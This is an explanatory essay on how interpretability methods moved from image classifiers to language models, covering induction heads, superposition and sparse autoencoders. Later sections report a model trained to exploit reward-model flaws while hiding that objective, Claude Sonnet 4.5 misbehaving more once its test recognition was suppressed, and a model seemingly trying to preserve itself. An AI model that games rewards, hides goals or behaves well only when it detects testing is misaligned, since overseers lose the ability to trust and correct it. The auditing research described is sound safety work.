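A head's weights form two circuits. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines how those tokens change the prediction. To read either circuit, the researchers multiplied weights together until the result connected tokens to tokens. They credited *Visualizing Weights* with the point that a weight means little until you know what it connects. Vision researchers had also multiplied weights to skip the bottlenecks in InceptionV1, but the ReLU in between made the result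 unreliable. A transformer with only attention layers has no such ReLU, so once you fix which tokens each head attends to, the rest of the calculation is linear apart from a rescaling step.

Reading weights this way revealed mistakes in the models. Suppose one head helps a small model complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". From either "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep", which raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head can't match the endings to the prepositions, so it must also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind in the weights, though they didn't measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance. These are trivial faults in a toy model, but someone could predict them from the weights without running a test, as the circuits researchers had said should be possible.

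### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in the 2021 paper needs two attention layers and completes patterns by copying. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again.

Take the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", and treat each word as one token:

1. A head in the first layer looks at the previous token and copies what it finds. The position of "Dursley" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
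2. At the second "Mrs", a head in the next layer searches for positions that carry "Mrs came before". It finds "Dursley".
3. That head copies what it found, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The head in the second layer is the induction head. A single layer can't do this because each head computes its attention only from the two tokens it is comparing, so it has no information about what came before either of them.

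Elhage and colleagues tested the account by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. The model could not rely on what it had learned about which words go together, but the induction heads still found the right token to copy. Researchers had tested curve detectors in a similar way, using drawn curves to remove the objects that usually come with a curve, such as clocks and cups.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then reported a harder test. His team found induction heads in its own two-layer models and replaced each head's attention with a simple hand-written rule. When they replaced the first head with "always look at the previous token", the model kept 99% of the head's benefit. For the induction head, "look for an exact earlier match" kept about 65%, and allowing matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. This test is the closest thing in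 language models to the hand-written curve detectors, and it shows that the explanation leaves out around a quarter of the induction head's benefit.

A bug in the team's software also hid some connections between heads in the original analysis. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads relied on an additional head, which attends to the last several tokens. The correction didn't change the basic mechanism, but the circuit was more complicated than the paper had claimed.

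Induction heads also show why attribution can mislead. When an induction head's attention is almost entirely on "Dursley", a small change to the information about the preceding "Mrs" barely affects that attention. The gradient is then close to 0, so a gradient-based method gives "Mrs" almost no credit, even though the head attends to "Dursley" only because of that information. The capped total of ear and snout detectors had the same problem.

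### How much do induction heads explain?

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues made a much larger claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability of a language model to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

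They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The drop in error over the course of a text grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a standard unit of prediction error) and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models also began to make mistakes you would expect from copying. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, for example, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

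Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the design of some small models. A head decides where to look by comparing its search with a "key" at each position. They mixed each key with the one before it:

new key<sub>j</sub> = s · key<sub>j</sub> + (1 − s) · key<sub>j−1</sub>

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, half of the key for "Dursley" comes from "Mrs", so a single head can find "Dursley" by searching for "Mrs". If induction produces in-context learning, one-layer models should now develop in-context learning. They did, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

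In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run such experiments on their largest models, and they rated their evidence for those models as medium and correlational. Some induction heads in a large model did more than copy text literally. One matched words across English, French and German, which made a broader role plausible but did not prove it.

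Later tests didn't support the broad claim, at least for few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by in-context learning. In few-shot learning, a model is given several worked examples of a task and then solves a new case. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-J, an open language model, some of the heads that matter for such tasks don't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. These "function-vector heads" carry a compact representation of the task, such as naming a country's capital.

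Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Because some heads score highly as both kinds, they removed the top induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with over a billion weights, removing the function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy a lot, while removing the induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, so much of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" to name two abilities.

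Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but that the reverse never happens. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the better one. The account of the induction circuit has held up well, unlike the claim about its importance. Research on curve detectors had similarly explained how a part works without establishing how much the network depends on it.

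### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, than with attention heads, because they could rarely work out what an MLP neuron responded to. They suspected superposition, which the vision researchers had proposed after seeing InceptionV1 spread a car feature over dog detectors. Nobody can check this in a real network, because its true features are unknown.

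Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got round this by making up the features. Their toy network has to squeeze n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover them:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>h + b) = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b)

Here x lists how active each feature is, h is the compressed version of x, and b is a bias. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training adjusts W and b to make the output as close as possible to x, and errors on more important features count for more.

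Say there are three features and two dimensions. The network can store the features as three arrows of length 1 on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by that feature's arrow. An arrow multiplied by itself gives 1, and multiplied by either of the others it gives −0.5. With the bias at 0, this is what happens:

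| Active features | Stored as h | Read back | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU removes the two false readings of −0.5. When two are active, they interfere with each other, and the network recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the network recovers none of them.

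Whether the triangle is better than the alternative depends on how often features are active together. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignore feature 3. Suppose the bias is 0, and each feature is either 0 or 1, is active independently with probability p, and matters equally. The expected total squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p for the alternative. At p = 0.1, the triangle's error is 0.017 and the alternative's is 0.1, about six times larger. At p = 0.5, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.5, so superposition is worse.

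The trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. When features were active most of the time, the toy network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first as pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions and then in other arrangements. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition, because it could not remove the false readings.

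The toy model is better evidence for superposition than the car circuit was, because its superposition arises from ordinary training and the researchers know every feature in the network. It also qualifies the earlier argument that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Those directions don't help if too many are active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that if each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, the number of features a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its dimensions, though rarer features allow more per dimension.

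They were careful about real networks, writing that it is "very unclear what to generalize". The pentagons may well be peculiar to the toy.

These ideas also came from outside vision research. The earliest mention of superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is in work by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Arora and colleagues suggested that the list for a word with several meanings might be the sum of separate lists, one for each meaning. Researchers working on word embeddings were also familiar with the idea that features are directions. In some embeddings, taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". In a field called compressed sensing, mathematicians had long studied how to recover a signal with few active parts from a small number of measurements.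 Research on image classifiers arrived at the superposition hypothesis separately, through polysemantic neurons, and this made superposition a problem that people reading circuits had to solve.

### Sparse autoencoders

In June 2022, Anthropic tried one of the remedies from *Zoom In* by training a network to have fewer polysemantic neurons. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the activation function it used raised the share of neurons people could understand. But a network that avoids superposition has room for fewer features, so it probably performs worse for its size.

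The other remedy, "unfolding" a network after training, became the sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activations, h, and rewrites them using a much longer list of features, f:

f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>h + b<sub>enc</sub>)

ĥ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>

The first line computes how active each feature is, and the second approximately rebuilds the original activations from those features. The loss penalizes both errors in rebuilding h and the total activity of the features, with λ setting the balance between them. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. Its length is held fixed because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the activity penalty by making f smaller and the directions longer.

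The triangle shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three arrows and must describe h = (1, 0). Setting the features to (1, 0, 0) rebuilds h perfectly. Setting them to (2, 1, 1) does too, because the three arrows add up to zero and adding an equal amount of each changes nothing. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is the true one in this example.

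The method relies on the assumption that the features the network really uses are the ones that give the sparsest description. If this is wrong, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well and still produce the wrong list of features. The list can depend on the sparsity penalty, λ. In Gorton's results on InceptionV1, for example, a double curve feature weakened when λ rose.

This technique also came from outside the circuits group. Neuroscientists had studied the general problem for decades as sparse coding, and computer scientists had studied it as dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues described it as probably the most natural mathematical way to state the problem of undoing superposition. Vision interpretability supplied the reason to apply the technique to a network's activations and a way to judge the result, by looking at what activates each feature across its whole range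 of activation.

In October 2023, Anthropic researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and extracted thousands of features. Many were far easier to understand than the neurons, including one that responded to Arabic script and another that responded to DNA sequences. Cunningham and colleagues independently developed the same approach that year.

A one-layer transformer is much simpler than the models people use, so it was unclear whether the method would work on those. In May 2024, Anthropic reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed this feature at a high value, the model steered conversations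 towards the bridge and said it was the bridge.

The bridge feature resembles CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, but the experiment on it is stronger than most of the vision work on features. Turning the feature up produced the predicted behaviour, which is evidence that the model uses it. However, the researchers picked this striking example from millions of features, and the autoencoder left a substantial part of the model's activations unexplained. Other results with sparse autoencoders have been disappointing.

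### Do different language models learn the same things?

The evidence for universality is better for induction heads than it was for any circuit in vision. Olsson and colleagues found the heads in models with anywhere from 2 to 40 layers. Most of those models were trained on the same text in the same order, which could have made them more alike, but other researchers looked at different models. Redwood found induction heads in its own models, and Tom Lieberum found likely ones in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Yin and Steinhardt studied them in three families of models from different developers.

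*Zoom In* set a higher standard than this, under which different models must have the same features connected by similar weights. Anthropic and Redwood met it by tracing the weights, but only in small models. In larger models, researchers identified induction heads by how they behave on repeated tokens. That is reasonable evidence that the same function recurs across models, but weaker evidence that each model computes it the same way.

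Features from sparse autoencoders also provide some support. In 2023, Anthropic compared two one-layer models trained from different random initial weights. Features from one model tended to match features from the other, and matched them better than they matched neurons in their own model. This is roughly what you would expect if the features are real and which neurons store them is partly accidental.

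The strongest form of universality looks wrong, though. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning, but the difference in their importance grew with model size. Two models can contain the same parts and rely on them to very different degrees. This is a more serious problem for learning about a large model from a small one than finding a few unfamiliar features.

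### From features back to circuits

Sparse autoencoders identify a model's features but don't show how the model computes one feature from another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for mapping these computations as attribution graphs and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first replaced the model's MLP layers with a substitute made of sparse features, trained to approximate the layers' outputs. They then fixed the attention patterns at their values for one prompt, a method introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in 2021. With both changes, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is linear, so multiplying an activation by a weight gives the contribution exactly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had described attribution as reliable under this linearity condition, but meeting it here required altering the model being analysed.

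For example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, it output "Sacramento". The circuits group had proposed this kind of test for the dog-head circuit but never published one.

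The weaknesses resemble those of the vision research. Each graph explains one prompt, much as the groups of neurons in 2018 explained one photograph. The substitute doesn't match the model perfectly, so the graphs leave out part of the computation. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graphs don't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. Anthropic reported that the method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

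### A hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game like Clarity's on a language model, and both Olah and Hubinger were among the authors.

One group trained a language model to pursue an objective without disclosing it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The group invented a list of reward model flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, then taught the model about these flaws and trained it to exploit them. The model's answers were also affected by flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits.

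Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it.

The successful teams in this exercise could look inside the model, but they also had its training data, which included documents describing the made-up flaws. They combined sparse autoencoders with searches through that data and ordinary questioning of the model. Either a feature for flaws in reward models or a well-chosen search could lead an auditor to the right documents. The exercise shows that people with broad access can find a planted objective and that interpretability tools can help, but it doesn't show how much the tools helped compared with the data.

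The teams' task was harder in one respect than finding the trojans in image classifiers, because nobody told them which output to suspect. But a person had again planted the fault, and the model hadn't developed it in ordinary training or learned to hide it from these particular tools.

Internal evidence has also appeared in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's testing. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed the concern that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found directions in its activations connected with fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed some of these directions, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Ordinary testing would have had trouble showing this, because the model could tell it was being tested. This work was a modest version of the pre-release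 audit that Olah had put at the top of his list.

### Reading what a model is about to say

Some recent work in the field draws less on vision research. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it does so by measuring an activation's average effect on the model's later output across many contexts.

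The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the concept "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. If that result holds up, it would help auditors, because a small part of the model's activity would carry much of its unspoken reasoning.

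The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access in people. Dehaene and Naccache, two leading proponents of that theory, wrote a commentary on the paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers during the work, which changed partly in response, so their commentary is an informed opinion but not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the results don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

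The Jacobian lens seems closest to the "logit lens", which a LessWrong user called Nostalgebraist devised to convert a transformer language model's intermediate activations directly into predictions of the next token. Like the gradient methods used on images, the Jacobian lens estimates how activations affect outputs, but there is no documented influence. It takes its labels from the language model's outputs, which are already words. This wasn't possible for most image classifiers. A curve detector has no word attached to it, so somebody had to look at pictures and decide what to call it.

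## What did not carry over?

Images suited these methods unusually well, and researchers lost most of the advantages when they moved to language models. In image classifiers, a program could adjust the input picture smoothly, many neurons had one recognizable meaning, the weights between neurons could be viewed as small pictures, and a few people could study a circuit by hand.

### Nothing lies between two words

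Feature visualization changes each pixel a little at a time, which works because every colour between green and red is a valid input. Text has no word halfway between "green" and "red". A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a program can adjust those numbers smoothly, but the result often doesn't match any real token.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to get around this on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They gave the model a blend of tokens instead of a single one, mixed in these proportions:

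softmax(z / t)

Here z holds a score for each token, and t is the temperature. If two tokens score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives a blend of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token makes up more than 99.9% of the blend. The program adjusts the scores by gradient steps while lowering the temperature, so the blend slowly turns into one token.

The search worked for some neurons and failed for others. Each run started from one of the ten sentences that most activated the neuron in a large collection of text, yet the program couldn't reliably get back to that starting activation. In one case, it gave the best word for a position, "hands", very little weight in the blend and couldn't recover it later. It ended up choosing among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. Another neuron responded to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar embeddings.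 A gradient doesn't help much in finding such a word, because the activation barely rises as the search approaches it.

The technique did work fairly well when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially for early layers.

### Guessing which word to swap

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, gave up on blends and searched among real tokens. They adapted a method that other researchers had developed for attacking chatbots:

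1. Start with 12 random tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position, which tokens would raise the activation most.
3. Make many copies of the prompt, each with one token swapped for one of the 512 most promising candidates at its position.
4. Run the model on every copy and keep the best, then return to step 2.

The gradient's role is much smaller here than it is with images. It only suggests candidates, using a straight-line estimate:

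estimated gain = g · (e<sub>new</sub> − e<sub>old</sub>)

The two e's are the embeddings of the new and old tokens, and g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the old embedding. This estimate is accurate for a tiny change, but swapping a token is a large change, so the program has to run the model to find the actual activation.

Optimizing a prompt only for high activation produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore penalized text to which a language model assigns low probability, much as vision researchers had penalized noisy images. They used eight penalty strengths at once, which gave prompts ranging from fluent and weakly activating to strange and strongly activating.

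Researchers tested the method on Pythia-12B, an open language model. One neuron responded to phrases that introduce examples, and optimization showed that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and even more strongly to doubled phrases such as "i.e. for example". As with images, optimization turned up inputs that someone looking through ordinary text would be unlikely to find. But below an activation of 5, the same neuron responded to many other things. Sixty runs from different random starts reached maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily miss what the neuron responds to most. For another neuron, the researchers could find no pattern in even the strongest prompts.

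Optimization also no longer outperformed a search of ordinary text when the prompts had to look reasonably natural. For random directions in the model, scanning 100 million tokens of text found slightly higher activations than optimizing prompts under that constraint.

The main practical problem is computing time. One run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so a run for each of 30 million features would take about 190 years. Scanning a large collection of text also takes a lot of computation, but one scan covers thousands of features at once.

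Later methods are better. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) let the model propose likely words as well as using the gradient, and tested this on 486 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It beat the original chatbot attack on 70.4% of the features, and three raters, one of them an author, found its prompts easier to interpret. Penalizing unlikely text didn't make the older method's prompts any clearer. Prompts that activated a feature more than the best dataset example were mostly easy to interpret.

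Cardoso and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is tractable for language models, which seems fair, but they still describe searching a dataset as the standard approach. Relying on dataset search may not lose much, since people learned at least as much from photographs as from optimized images.

Another advantage of dataset examples in language models is that a second language model can read them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual procedure. The second model gets texts that activate a feature to different degrees and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to estimate the feature's activation on other texts, and the description's score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activations.

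Automated scoring replaces the person who named neurons by looking at pictures, but the average score can mislead. Suppose an autoencoder has 990 readable features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 10 unreadable ones that are active on every token. Then 99% of its features are readable, but an average token activates about one readable feature and ten unreadable ones, so only about 9% of the active features are readable. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

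### Most neurons were a jumble

The circuits group could start from single neurons because many of them made sense, including about three in ten across InceptionV1 by Olah's estimate.

Amodei recalls that the team at Anthropic found some language-model neurons that represented clear words or concepts, but that the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche". He doesn't give a count, so the size of the difference from vision is hard to judge, but it was enough to hold up the work until sparse autoencoders gave researchers a different unit to study.

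Amodei blames superposition, which might be worse in text. In toy models, a layer can store more features per neuron when each feature is rarely active. Most names, places and technical terms appear in very few sentences, while curves and patches of fur appear in a large share of photographs. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can count a real model's features to check it.

*Zoom In* had allowed a feature to be any direction, so its theory survived the change from neurons to autoencoder features. But researchers lost a fixed list of things to study. Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can look up unit 4e:55 and argue about what it does, while two people who train different autoencoders on the same language model may get different features and first have to argue about whether those features belong to the model. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding text that activates a chosen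 part of a language model, still treats autoencoder features as a more precise target than neurons.

### Connections that change with the text

The weights between two curve detectors form a 5 × 5 grid in which the arch is visible, so a wrong account of the circuit would look wrong. Attention heads don't have such a grid, because each head chooses its positions again for every text. The share of attention that a head gives to token q is:

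share(q) = e<sup>s(q)</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s(j)</sup>

Here s(q) measures how well token q matches the head's query, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. If "Dursley" scores 3 and two other tokens score 0, "Dursley" gets 91% of the head's attention. If a fourth token also scores 3, the share for "Dursley" drops to 48%. This roughly halves the effect of "Dursley" on the output, though the word and the model's weights have not changed.

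In InceptionV1, by contrast, the weight from an arch detector to a later detector is the same for every photograph. The ReLU can still change how much that weight matters, as it did for the boundary detector, so reading the weights alone was never enough. But researchers at least knew which positions were connected. In a language model, they need to explain both what an attention head passes on and when it does so. Anthropic's attribution graphs explain only what the head passes on.

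Symmetry also saved the vision researchers a great deal of work, because one explanation covered every rotated copy of a detector. Text has no obvious equivalent, since reversing or shuffling a sentence usually destroys its meaning. A language model may have several induction heads, but rotating the weights of one doesn't produce the weights of another.

### How long would it take by hand?

The curve circuit has around 50,000 weights and took months to understand. A language model with 200 billion weights has 4 million times as many. If one person took three months to understand each group of 50,000 weights, the whole model would take them a million years.

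This crude estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many pieces may resemble one another and an auditor wouldn't need to understand all of them. But no plausible correction would make the job possible by hand.

The problem looks less extreme when measured in features instead of weights. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may have a billion or more, which would make the known share about 3%. Anthropic's researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and he expects there to be millions, so they were working on automating the search.

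### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Automation only helps if the features it finds are useful. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested this on a practical task. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, another open model from Google, to try to detect whether a user wants something harmful.

The task was deliberately difficult. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Other prompts were harmless but disguised to look harmful, such as one that asked only how many words a dangerous request contains. Some jailbreaks and disguises appeared only in the final test, along with prompts from new datasets.

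The simple method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations. A program chooses the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts in a labelled training set score higher than harmless ones. Researchers used probes long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was in use. The other method applied the same idea to one or a few sparse autoencoder features.

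Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do better than a probe on the new prompts. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidents of the training data, but they thought a few meaningful features should capture what makes a prompt harmful. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

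| Prompts | Number | Linear probe | Performance lost when a probe used the autoencoder's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,046 | 1.0 | 0.0009 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 1,014 | 1.0 | 0.0018 |
| New datasets, jailbreaks and disguises | 3,850 | 0.999 | 0.048 |

The linear probe was almost perfect everywhere. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts well. Small groups of features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. As the last column shows, the autoencoder had discarded some information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, which may be part of the cause.

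The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, so the probe benefited too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found much the same across many datasets. Autoencoders occasionally won on a single dataset but didn't consistently improve on simpler methods, which could also find flaws in the data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough method to compare with. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

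Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who led the auditing game with a hidden objective, objected that probing was the wrong test. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into understandable features, a probe using only a few of them might not handle new prompts much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers handle unfamiliar data better when they rely on a few concepts, which isn't a claim about autoencoders. Nanda replied that he had also changed his mind because of other failed applications and known flaws in the features, and that a method should help with tasks people care about.

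The experiment seems to be weak evidence about whether autoencoders find a model's real features, but good evidence that they aren't the best tool when you have labelled examples. An auditor may not have labelled examples of a model deceiving people, and Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where such data is missing. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that it would often be missing if people put serious effort into making it.

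Marks also conceded that a simple search of the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative to the autoencoder in his own auditing game. Nanda still counts the game among the field's best successes, because one of the teams with an autoencoder found the objective first, by a wide margin.

### Giving up on complete understanding

Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Olah's vision research helped draw him to the field. In September 2025, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the curve detectors and similar neurons had made it seem plausible that people could fully understand a network, or at least get very far. He had thought this was worth trying even though it might well fail.

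By 2025 he thought it hadn't worked out. He no longer expected anyone to understand a model well enough to say that the unexplained part was too small to contain deception. He still wanted people to work on interpretability, but said he had moved from expecting a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to expecting a high chance of a medium one. Probes were one reason for optimism, because they take little enough compute to run every time someone uses a model. He warned against being too impressed by the 0.999, though, since nobody had yet made a serious attempt to fool such probes in real use.

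His team announced a matching change of strategy around 1 December 2025, when he gave a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks and would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest method first.

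Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize tests. The model's misbehaviour rate on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction they had found by comparing the model's activations on just two contrasting prompts. This resembles removing the buzzsaw direction from the CoinRun agent, and autoencoders did no better. The researchers got a useful result while understanding very little of the model.

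Google DeepMind gives several reasons why complete reverse engineering still looks far off. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. When a researcher removes one component of a model, others may compensate, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. If it contributed 3 to an output and another component adds 2 once it is gone, the output falls by only 1. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining.

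The team also criticized its own work from 2024, when it had judged autoencoders mostly by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations and learned little about whether they were useful. Leavitt and Morcos had warned in 2020 about research that feels like progress without testing a strong hypothesis. The team acknowledges that using concrete tasks also has risks. A lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching models that openly write about lying, but still miss a model that lies without writing about it.

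In a companion post, Google DeepMind says one of its aims is to work out why a model took a harmful action. Nanda's team had already investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and concluded that it was just confused. Olah wanted to use interpretability to answer this kind of question, but Nanda's team doesn't think that requires a near-complete account of the network.

The team still regards ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, argues for keeping the ambition. It argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that these networks should be easier to understand because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. The comparison with biology can also support Nanda, who agreed with his interviewer that biologists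 know a great deal about bacteria without understanding everything in them.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Amodei was much more hopeful in 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was more cautious, though people often treat the goal as the forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) there would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI. He worried that powerful AI might arrive before then.

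Amodei wants something like a medical scan, which can find most diseases without explaining the whole body. He and Nanda both value tests in which people search for a planted fault. They disagree mainly on whether mapping more features and circuits will make such a scan reliable, or whether simple tools will keep doing as well.

The results available by late 2026 fit Nanda's view better. Attribution graphs gave a satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts, and the best-known success on a commercial model used a direction taken from two prompts. Anthropic hasn't abandoned the larger aim, as its July 2026 paper on the J-space shows, but Nanda doesn't seem to have returned to it. A June 2026 copy of *Neel Nanda*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, still describes him as more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability and more optimistic about pragmatic work.

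Anthropic's 2027 deadline hasn't passed. Even then, it may be unclear whether the goal was met, because Amodei's essay doesn't define "most" or "reliably", and nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to count against.

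## Does this show that alignment research was possible before 2019?

People can agree on everything the vision researchers found and still answer this question differently, because they count different things as alignment research. Work on image classifiers could have contributed:

- tools that people later used to make AI systems safer
- concepts that later safety research depended on
- general facts about trained networks
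- findings about misalignment itself, such as how a system comes to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

The evidence is strongest for the concepts that came from the vision work. Anthropic's researchers adopted circuits, polysemantic neurons and the problem of superposition from it, and credited it. The dates complicate the case a little, since the circuits group began interpreting weights in 2018 but didn't publish until 2020. Someone who accepts only results published before 2019 has to rely mainly on *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and Network Dissection.

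Some general findings from image classifiers have also held for language models. Separately trained networks often form the same features, and the gradient can be zero for a part of the network that matters. Olah's forecast that networks would become easier to interpret as they improved also came from studying image classifiers, but it has held up much worse.

There is less evidence that the vision work produced tools that were used later. Feature visualization never became a standard tool for language models. Removing a direction from a network to see how its behaviour changes is now a common test, but researchers could easily have thought of it without the vision work. Clarity's auditing game is a better example, because Olah and Hubinger both worked on the language-model version in 2025.

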